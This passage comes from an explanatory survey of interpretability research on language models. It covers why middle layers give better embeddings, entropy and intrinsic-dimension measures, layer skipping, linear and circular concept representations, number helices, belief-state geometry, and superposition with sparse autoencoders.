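| Pythia, 410 million | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba, 130 million | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

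The last column is weak evidence. This Pythia model has 24 layers, so even if all of them were equally good and the best one were decided by chance, the last layer would lose on about 96 per cent of the tasks. Choosing the best layer by its test score also inflates the third column somewhat. The location of the best layers is more convincing, because they tend to be near the middle in several kinds of model, and chance alone would spread them over the whole depth.

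The last layer may score lower even if it hasn't lost information. Only the ten classification tasks train a classifier on the embeddings. The other 22 compare distances or angles between embeddings, which a few large components unrelated to the topic can distort. A linear probe could give such components little weight, so the last layer might score nearly as well as the middle one when probed.

### How evenly the activations spread

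To explain the advantage of middle layers, Skean and colleagues measured how evenly each layer's vectors spread over the available directions. Let Z be a matrix with one row for each token of a text. The matrix K = ZZᵀ contains the dot products of all pairs of tokens, and its eigenvalues measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The *matrix-based entropy* is

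S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and e^S can be read as an effective number of dimensions. (Skean and colleagues define a whole family of entropies and mostly use this member of it.)

If two directions have shares of 0.5 each, S = ln 2 = 0.693, and the effective dimension is 2. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, S = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and the effective dimension is 1.38. Both sets of vectors occupy a plane, but the second lies close to a line.

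In Pythia, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers later. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, with milder changes. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model trained on next-token prediction filters out details that don't help the prediction, whereas BERT processes all the tokens at once, so there is less need to discard anything. The drop in Pythia grows during training and is deeper in larger models. Replacing tokens with repeated ones deepens it further, as expected if the middle layers remove redundancy.

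Skean and colleagues also compared five image transformers. In four of them (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), probe accuracy on image classes kept rising up to the last layer, as it did in ResNet-50. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image patch by patch in a fixed order, as a language model predicts tokens, and it had a drop in entropy and its best accuracy in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that next-element prediction causes this middle-layer pattern in both text and images.

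Mamba doesn't fit this conclusion well. It also predicts the next token, but both papers describe its entropy curve as flatter than Pythia's. However, one figure caption in the later paper groups the two together. If Mamba's curve is flat, next-token training alone doesn't produce the drop, and middle layers can outperform the last layer without it, as Mamba's do.

The evidence that compression improves a model is also mixed. In the earlier paper, Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Mamba 2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 3 scored 63.9 per cent, and its score was negatively correlated with entropy in the middle layers (−0.43). Mamba 2 showed no such relationship, but it scored 26.8 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. In the later paper, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained further on mathematics had higher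 entropy than the original, which the researchers interpret as keeping more context for multi-step reasoning. If both low and high entropy can be signs of better processing, entropy alone can't measure the quality of a representation.

### One very large vector

The drop in entropy may come mostly from a single token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in many language models, the first token's vector becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer within the first few layers. The paper proves that a vector much longer than the others must create one dominant direction, which lowers the entropy. Across models, the change in the first token's vector length correlated at −0.9 with the change in entropy. The same layers also develop attention sinks, in which many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token.

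One very long token vector can sharply lower the entropy. Ten token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, have an effective dimension of 10. If one of them grows to length 100 while the other nine stay the same, its share of the total squared length becomes 10,000/10,009, and the effective dimension falls to 1.01.

*Layer by Layer* supports this explanation. Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points inside each layer and found the strong drop in the residual stream, but only mild compression in the normalised vectors that attention receives. Normalisation rescales every token's vector to a similar length, so one huge vector no longer dominates. The rest of the layer therefore works with vectors that are much less compressed than the residual stream's entropy suggests. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would show how much compression remains in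 the other tokens.

*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same sequence of changes in Evo, a DNA model. The first token's activations surge at layer 11 and the other measures collapse at the same layer, so the paper recommends taking embeddings from layer 10, just before the compression. This choice is based partly on the geometry and on numerical stability, so it is not independent evidence that layer 10 performs best. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression makes embeddings good.

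### Intrinsic dimension

Measuring *intrinsic dimension* gives nearly the opposite picture of the middle layers. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a small region of the set. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1 even if it winds through a space of thousands of dimensions.

The common estimator, TwoNN, uses each point's two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the volume around a point grows as the d-th power of the radius, so when d is large, a small increase in radius takes in many more points and μ stays close to 1. If the points are locally spread evenly, the average of ln μ is 1/d, and the estimate is

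d = 1 / average(ln μ)

An average of 0.05, which means that the second neighbour is typically about 5 per cent farther away, gives a dimension of 20.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that the intrinsic dimension of representations rises to a peak and then falls across layers. The peak is much smaller for random text, and untrained models don't have one, so it depends on learned processing of language. Representations do poorly on syntactic and semantic probing tasks until roughly the peak, and fairly well after it.

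*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) reproduced the peak on 50,000 Wikipedia passages, using each passage's last-token vector. OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak in their late layers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found a similar hump with another estimator.

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the peak was about 19 to 22 in all six language models tested, or 1 to 3 per cent of the 768 to 2,048 dimensions available. By contrast, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reports that the peak grew with model size in a family of image generators, reaching 28 in a medium model and 32 in a large one. In the protein models covered by the same paper, the peak came within the first third of the layers.

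Low entropy and high intrinsic dimension are compatible, because entropy depends on how far the points extend in each direction, while intrinsic dimension depends on how they are arranged locally. Points spread evenly around a circle have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, so their effective dimension is 2, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone specifies each point. Points that fill an elongated patch of a plane have an intrinsic dimension of 2, but they can have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which give an effective dimension of only 1.38.

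The two measurements also use different points. The entropy that drops in Pythia is computed from the tokens within one text, while the intrinsic dimension in the Wikipedia experiment is computed from the last tokens of thousands of different texts. The first token's huge vector dominates the entropy but isn't included in the intrinsic dimension. The middle layers can therefore compress the tokens of a single text while distinguishing between texts in more ways than earlier or later layers do.

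### Specialisation for the next token

A simpler explanation for the weakness of last layers is that they specialise in predicting the next token. The model uses the last activation vector to score every token in the vocabulary, so properties of the text that don't affect the next token are of no use there. If two texts on different subjects both continue with "the", their last vectors can be similar.

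This explanation also covers the image classifiers, whose last layers specialise in exactly the classes that the probes predict. LLM2Vec fits too, since it was trained further to produce embeddings and gained the least from switching to a middle layer, although it was also the largest of the three models in the table. MAE also fits, even though it learns to reconstruct hidden patches and its last layer is best for classification. It uses a separate decoder for the reconstruction, which researchers discard after training, so what they call the last layer was in the middle of the network during training. BEiT has no such decoder, so its steady improvement remains a problem for the explanation.

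*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) used recordings of brain activity to test what each layer represents. The layers whose activations best predicted activity in language areas had high intrinsic dimension (the correlation was 0.85). After intrinsic dimension peaked, the representations shifted towards predicting the next token. Such correlations across layers need caution, because any two quantities that rise and fall once over the depth of a network will correlate strongly. The paper's evidence from training is somewhat better. As Pythia trained, the peak in intrinsic dimension moved between layers and settled at those that best predicted brain activity.

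### Skipping layers

Apart from the erasures in BERT, the evidence so far describes activations without changing them. Researchers can test what the later layers contribute by leaving them out. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mostly on ten school mathematics problems.

They first measured how much each layer changes the residual stream, as the length of what it adds divided by the length of the stream. This ratio should fall somewhat as the stream grows. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest, the stream would have length √ℓ after ℓ layers, and the ratio would fall gradually from 0.32 after 10 layers to 0.16 after 40. The actual ratio stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network and then dropped sharply. Most layers in the first half added vectors that pointed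 partly against the stream, which suggests that they remove information, while layers in the second half tended to reinforce the stream.

To skip layer s, Csordás and colleagues passed its input on unchanged, setting h_{s+1} = h_s, and let the remaining layers run. If a later layer normally adds the vector c and now adds c̄, the effect of the skip on that layer is

‖c − c̄‖ / ‖c‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed the later layers much less, but it harmed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers therefore matter for the output but work largely independently of each other. These comparisons use the largest effect over all tokens and problems, because some computations may need a layer only rarely.

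Csordás and colleagues next skipped a layer only for the early tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. Attention can pass information from one token to later ones at any layer, so this means later tokens get nearly everything they need from earlier ones in the first half of the layers. The second half mainly refines the prediction at each token. When they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each depth, the top five tokens began to match the final top five about halfway through the layers.

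This is the most direct support for the specialisation explanation because it shows a change in what the layers do as well as in how their activations look. However, the main experiments use few problems from one domain, and Csordás and colleagues did not test the layers as text embeddings. Skipping one layer can also understate its role if another layer does the same work.

Csordás and colleagues summarise earlier studies that removed or rearranged layers in other ways. Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones, except at the beginning and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, but the model became worse at mathematics. Layers that seem dispensable on a test of factual knowledge such as MMLU can therefore still be necessary for other tasks.

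Csordás and colleagues found no tendency for harder problems to depend on deeper layers, either across the difficulty levels of a mathematics benchmark or across questions that require combining more facts. Such a tendency would be expected if a model used its layers as successive steps of reasoning. In arithmetic problems, replacing a token's vector with an uninformative average affected the answer only when done before about the middle of the network, and the later steps of a calculation didn't use later layers. The results for questions that combine two facts were less clear.

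They also fitted linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as with the two sizes of BERT. The deeper model seems to divide similar computation into smaller steps instead of adding new kinds at the end. The smaller steps still appear to be useful, because among 132 openly available language models, the deeper ones generally performed better, even after accounting for other aspects of size.

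## Directions, circles and other shapes that concepts take

Linear probes, concept erasure and edits that add a vector all treat a concept as a direction in representation space. Researchers call this assumption the *linear representation hypothesis*. Elhage and colleagues stated it in 2022 as the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

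The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that every concept a network uses has its own direction, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The weak form is that some concepts do. This is almost impossible to refute, since finding a concept without a direction doesn't contradict it. It is also true, because editing the directions for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT changes the model's moves. The more useful questions are which concepts have directions, in which layers, and what shapes the other concepts take.

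### Word analogies

The early evidence came from word vectors, when Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If this held generally, a single offset would turn any male word into its female counterpart. To test such offsets, researchers take an analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", compute woman − man + king, and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from word co-occurrence counts, reportedly reached 75 per cent accuracy on such questions. On BATS, a larger benchmark, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

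The usual scoring also makes the test easier, because it excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. In "dog is to dogs as cat is to what?", the offset from "dog" to "dogs" may be so short that adding it to "cat" gives a point still nearest to "cat". With "cat" excluded, the nearest word is probably "cats", which is correct even if the offset contributed nothing.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, repeated the test without excluding anything. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers and built analogies from the hidden vectors. Shortened to three numbers, one example is

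⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩

The right sequence came first 99.2 per cent of the time. In ModernBERT, which turns whole sentences into vectors, replacing one subject with another moved the vector in nearly the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence (cosine similarity 0.89).

Zhang and McCoy also point out that a sum of concept vectors doesn't record their order. If a hidden vector were the sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7, the sequences 2 1 7 and 7 1 2 would have the same hidden vector, and no network could reverse them. A separate vector for every combination of number and position would solve this, but natural language would require an enormous number of them. They propose that networks multiply a vector for the content by a vector for its position and add up the products. This formula accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in the vectors of three sentence-embedding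 models, and over 60 per cent in three large language models. The analogies are not evidence for this formula over an arbitrary vector for every combination, because the unchanged positions would cancel out in either case.

### Places, dates and syntax trees

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for concepts with numerical values by fitting ridge regression probes to activations of Llama-2 and Pythia. The probes recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Each coordinate needs only one weighted sum of the activations, so two directions are enough to draw a map. The probes improved with depth until about halfway through the network and then levelled off. These results don't show whether the model uses the map, but the birth-year swaps described earlier suggest that Llama-2 uses a similar direction at least in part.

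A linear map can also recover a structure that isn't a number. In a syntax tree, each word has a link to the word it depends on. In "the dog that chased the cats barked", "dog" is one link from "barked", while "cats" is three links away despite standing next to it. Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for a matrix B that makes squared distances between activation vectors match the number of links:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

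Squared distances between points can match the path lengths in any tree. If every link has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, the squared distance between the ends of a path of k links is k, by Pythagoras' theorem. Ordinary distances would fail for a word with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be at distance 1 from the word and 2 from the other dependents, so every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three points. According to Lee and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning kept the map linear so that the probe would not learn to parse sentences by itself.

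A relation between two things, such as a country and its capital, can be linear too. Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tried to predict the last-layer vector of the object ("Paris") from a middle-layer vector of the subject ("France"), with one matrix and one constant vector for the whole relation:

h_object = W h_subject + b

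The word-analogy offset is the special case in which W is the identity matrix. Hernandez and colleagues had already found that linear maps work for countries and capitals but not for companies and chief executives, although the models learn both relations well. Merullo and colleagues linked this difference to the training data of GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Linear maps tended to work when the subject and object often occurred together in that data, and to fail when they rarely did. This is a correlation, and frequent pairs may differ from rare ones in other ways, since capitals, for example, change less often than chief executives.

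### Weekdays on a circle

Weekdays fit on a circle, which needs two dimensions, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined when a two-dimensional representation counts as a single unit. It counts unless rotating the axes can split it into two statistically independent coordinates, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle counts because a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical coordinates, so the two are not independent.

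Researchers searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible representations, which span several dimensions and cannot be split into simpler ones. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activation vectors from a few active features in a large learned set. They grouped features that point in similar directions and inspected the activations that each group rebuilds. In GPT-2, weekdays, months and years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility.

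Suppose Monday is day 0 and day k has the coordinates

(x, y) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Moving m days ahead then means rotating the point by the angle θ = 2πm/7:

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

Friday is day 4, at (−0.90, −0.43). Moving four days ahead rotates this point by an angle θ, with cos θ = −0.90 and sin θ = −0.43. This gives x′ = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 and y′ = 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78, which is Tuesday's position. If the days were on a line, 4 + 4 would give 8, and the network would need an extra step to subtract 7. For a fixed number of days, the rotation is a single matrix multiplication. If the number comes from the prompt, the network has to multiply coordinates from two inputs, which a purely linear layer can't do.

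Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 weekday and 143 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, no better than guessing, even though weekdays and months also form circles in its activations.

They then fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations to the circle. The limit of five matters because seven points that span six dimensions can be mapped onto a circle in any order. To intervene, they moved the point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. So the circle contains nearly all the information that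 later layers need about which day the prompt mentions, but the experiment doesn't show how those layers calculate the answer.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both a line and several circles in the vectors for the numbers 0 to 99. They model the vector for a number a as a matrix C times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

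With one value of T, this would be an ordinary helix, which circles an axis while moving along it. Each T works like a dial with T positions. The dial for T = 10 records the last digit, and the one for T = 2 records whether the number is even. To add 38 to 27, a network could turn the ten-position dial eight steps, from 7 to 5, and the hundred-position dial 38 steps, from 27 to 65.

To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector for one number in a prompt with the fitted vector for another. They measured how much the replacement raised the score of the answer that would now be correct. The table gives the largest average effect at any layer. It also gives the effects of using the full original vector, its top principal components, or a polynomial in a instead.

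| Task | Full vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86 per cent of the effect of the full vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. In the last three tasks, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that the number vectors contain structure that the formula misses.

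Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds a and b. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert this helix into the answer.

### Why the weekday circle may not turn

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about weekdays and months with ordinary addition rather than by rotating a circle of weekdays or months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same circular representations it uses for ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 to February.

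Distributed alignment search indicated that the model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, but circular structure for the answer doesn't reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25. Patching the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months often made the model answer "February". Patching activations from month questions into sums made it produce the expected number (or that number plus 100) more than 60 per cent of the time. The model distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March, and a rotation around a circle of twelve months would have discarded that difference.

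The model's errors also fit this account. Most occur when the answer wraps around the end of the year or week, where adding first and converting afterwards requires an extra step. These cases would be no harder than others if the model used a rotation.

These findings are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle at the token that names the day or month. That circle represents which day or month the prompt mentions. Later layers then convert that day or month into a number and do the addition.

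### A ring or seven separate points

Drawing a circle through the seven points for the days of the week suggests that the positions between them also represent times, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the vector for Monday towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved the vector for the day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. They then moved the vector halfway to its neighbour in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An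 edit of the same size along a separate direction for early and late, outside the plane of the circle, changed it by between one and two hours.

Uncertainty between two days doesn't place the activation between them on the circle either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the two days. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states.

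Wurgaft and colleagues produced smooth changes in an earlier experiment, but they edited a late layer, where edits affect the output scores almost directly. There are also only seven weekdays, so separate states are less surprising here than they would be for colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for later work.

It is less clear why the models have a circle at all if they don't rotate it or use the space between the days. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to the text. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. The eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table with this symmetry are sines and cosines, and a pair of them places the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that word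 vectors learned from such statistics take this shape. They also report that the circle remains when all sentences in which two months occur together are removed. They explain this with a hidden variable that controls the statistics. This could be the season, which also affects which other words appear near each month.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, including the symmetry of musical chords, whose vectors form the circle of fifths. On this account, a model can learn a circle without using it to calculate, as GPT-2 apparently did.

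### Character counts on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the model does calculate with a curved shape. In text with a fixed line width, a line has to break when the next word won't fit. In one of their prompts, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings the count to 46, which fits, while "aluminum" would bring it to 51. A language model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the count from the length of each token.

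Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations after layer 1 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe on the same layer's activations still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, because it needs only one direction along which the curve advances steadily, as a helix does along its axis. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the activations lie along a straight line.

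Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line of limited length, 150 counts would be too close together to distinguish easily. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts close together but separates them better than a line would. Ten features, each active over its own range of counts, divide the curve into overlapping stretches.

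The interventions confirmed that the model uses this six-dimensional space. Erasing it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, within this space alone, changed whether the model broke the line.

The model also represents the line width on a curve of its own, which it compares with the curve for the character count. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset, which produces a large dot product when the line is nearly full. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate how many characters remain. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

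### Beliefs in a triangle

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted a shape before looking for it, whereas in the cases so far researchers found the shape first and explained it afterwards. They trained small transformers on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The ideal predictor can't see the states, so it keeps a probability for each one and updates these probabilities after every token.

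One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. At first, each of the three steps is equally likely to come next. If the first digit is 0, it is either the fixed 0 (probability 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 0 (1/6). The next step is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 1 follows, only the first option remains, so the next digit must be the random one. In matrix form, the update is

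η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where η is the row of probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving between states while emitting token x, and 1 is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 specify a point in a triangle, or two-dimensional simplex. For the Mess3 process, the points that the ideal predictor can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream of the last layer to these points and recovered the fractal. The result held when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which inputs belonged to which points, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

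The probabilities contain more information than the next-token prediction. In the example above, 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start and after the sequence 01, but the ideal predictor knows what follows the next digit only in the second case. Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that has 36 distinct sets of probabilities, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between these sets (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between the predictions (R² = 0.31). For this process, the regression needed the activations of all layers, not just the last, presumably because distinctions that don't affect the next token are no longer needed there.

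These experiments didn't include interventions, but Emneby and colleagues edited activations in a small transformer trained on Mess3. As mentioned earlier, edits along least-squares directions were ineffective. Edits along ridge directions worked, reducing the error of the resulting predictions from 0.214 to 0.002, although the ridge probe's picture of the triangle was visibly distorted and the least-squares probe's was almost perfect. So the transformer does use the probabilities, but the probe that gives the better picture of them misses the directions that affect predictions.

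The triangle also depends on where in the network the activations are measured. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that in transformers trained on Mess3, the activations form a markedly different fractal after the attention step, and only the final layer's output matches the ideal predictor's fractal.

### Why concepts should have directions at all

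One explanation for linearity starts from the way language models produce their output. The probability of a token depends on the dot product of the last activation vector h with that token's row u in the unembedding matrix, so

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h · (u_king − u_queen)

The choice between "king" and "queen" therefore has a direction in the last layer, whatever the training data. This doesn't explain why the same direction would also separate "man" from "woman". Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that training on next-token prediction by gradient descent favours such shared directions.

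*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) attributes the success of linear interpretability to the architecture. The unembedding matrix and the value and output matrices of attention heads take only weighted sums of the residual stream. When one of these matrices computes w·h from a residual stream vector h, a concept can affect the result only through the component of h along the weight vector w, which is the same in every context. The paper proves that any concept read in this way must occupy a fixed subspace. The theorem assumes that a linear operation can recover the concept, so it leaves open whether networks pass some concepts only through the nonlinear feed-forward layers.

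To test their account, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. With other random seeds, the network did arrange the numbers in circles and the linear probe succeeded, so a nonlinear output step allows linear structure but does not require it.

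Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical arguments from next-token training apply only to the last layer, yet experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. For example, linear probes and edits for sentiment work best there, and a study of six concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The architectural argument does apply to middle layers, since attention heads read from the residual stream at every depth, but it gives no reason to expect those layers to be more linear than the last.

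### What a testable claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues argue that "concepts are linear" can't be tested until it names a model, a layer, a concept and a set of data. They also separate two claims. The first is that the concept is linearly represented, which means that some matrix W and constant vector b satisfy

average loss(Wh + b, y) ≤ ε

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, y is the correct value of the concept for the input, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. The average runs over the chosen data. The second claim is that the model uses this representation. Researchers have to test this claim with a specified intervention.

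Whether the weekday in the circle example counts as linear depends on how y is defined. It does if y is a point on the circle, because two weighted sums then recover y perfectly. If y is instead the number of the day from 1 to 7, the best weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates accounts for only 66 per cent of its variance. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat plane, and nonlinear in another, because one direction can't represent it.

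## How one space holds more features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. A language model has to represent far more people, places, topics and grammatical patterns than that. If each has its own direction, they can't all be at right angles.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this overlap is why many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 have a single clear meaning, such as detecting a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. An activation function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors representing one feature per neuron. But a network that stores more features than it has neurons, as in superposition, can't give every feature its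 own neuron.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that if the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. To recover the features, the network takes the dot product of this vector with each direction and applies ReLU.

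| Active features | Activation vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

One active feature comes back perfectly because ReLU removes its negative interference with the other two. Two active features each come back at half strength, and three cancel out. Both neurons are polysemantic because the first changes whenever any of the three features is active, and the second responds to features 2 and 3 in opposite ways.

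The triangle works better when features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative, giving two features perpendicular directions and always guessing p for the third, has an error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, its error is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for the alternative.

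Elhage and colleagues saw the same switch in trained networks. They gave small networks five features of different importance and a hidden space of two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they represented four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 per cent they represented all five as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never used superposition. Features that tended to occur together ended up perpendicular where possible, while those that never occurred together ended up opposite each other, where their interference does no harm.

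The larger toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) have 1,000 features. Nearly every feature's vector has a length close to 0 or 1, and frequent features are better represented. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition. All these toy models are small networks trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear which findings carry over to real networks, and they suspected that the neat polygons are partly specific to their set-up.

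Superposition causes much less interference in high-dimensional spaces. In the plane, three directions spread as evenly as possible have pairwise cosines of −0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their interference adds up to about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, which is small next to a signal of 1. If 4,096 others are active, the interference is as large as the signal. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the practical limit is how many features are active at once.

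### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

A researcher who records activation vectors doesn't know the feature directions or how many there are. Principal component analysis can't recover overlapping directions, because its components are all at right angles. A sparse autoencoder allows directions at other angles and assumes that only a few features are active at once.

1. The *encoder* computes an activation for each of F features, where F is usually much larger than the number of dimensions: f_i = ReLU(e_i·h + b_i). Here h is the activation vector, and the autoencoder learns the weights e_i and the bias b_i.
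2. A *sparsity rule* keeps most of these activations at zero. The original rule is a penalty on their sum. A later version, TopK, keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero.
3. The *decoder* rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions: ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i, where the autoencoder also learns the directions d_i and the constant vector c.

With the penalty version, training minimises the average of

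‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

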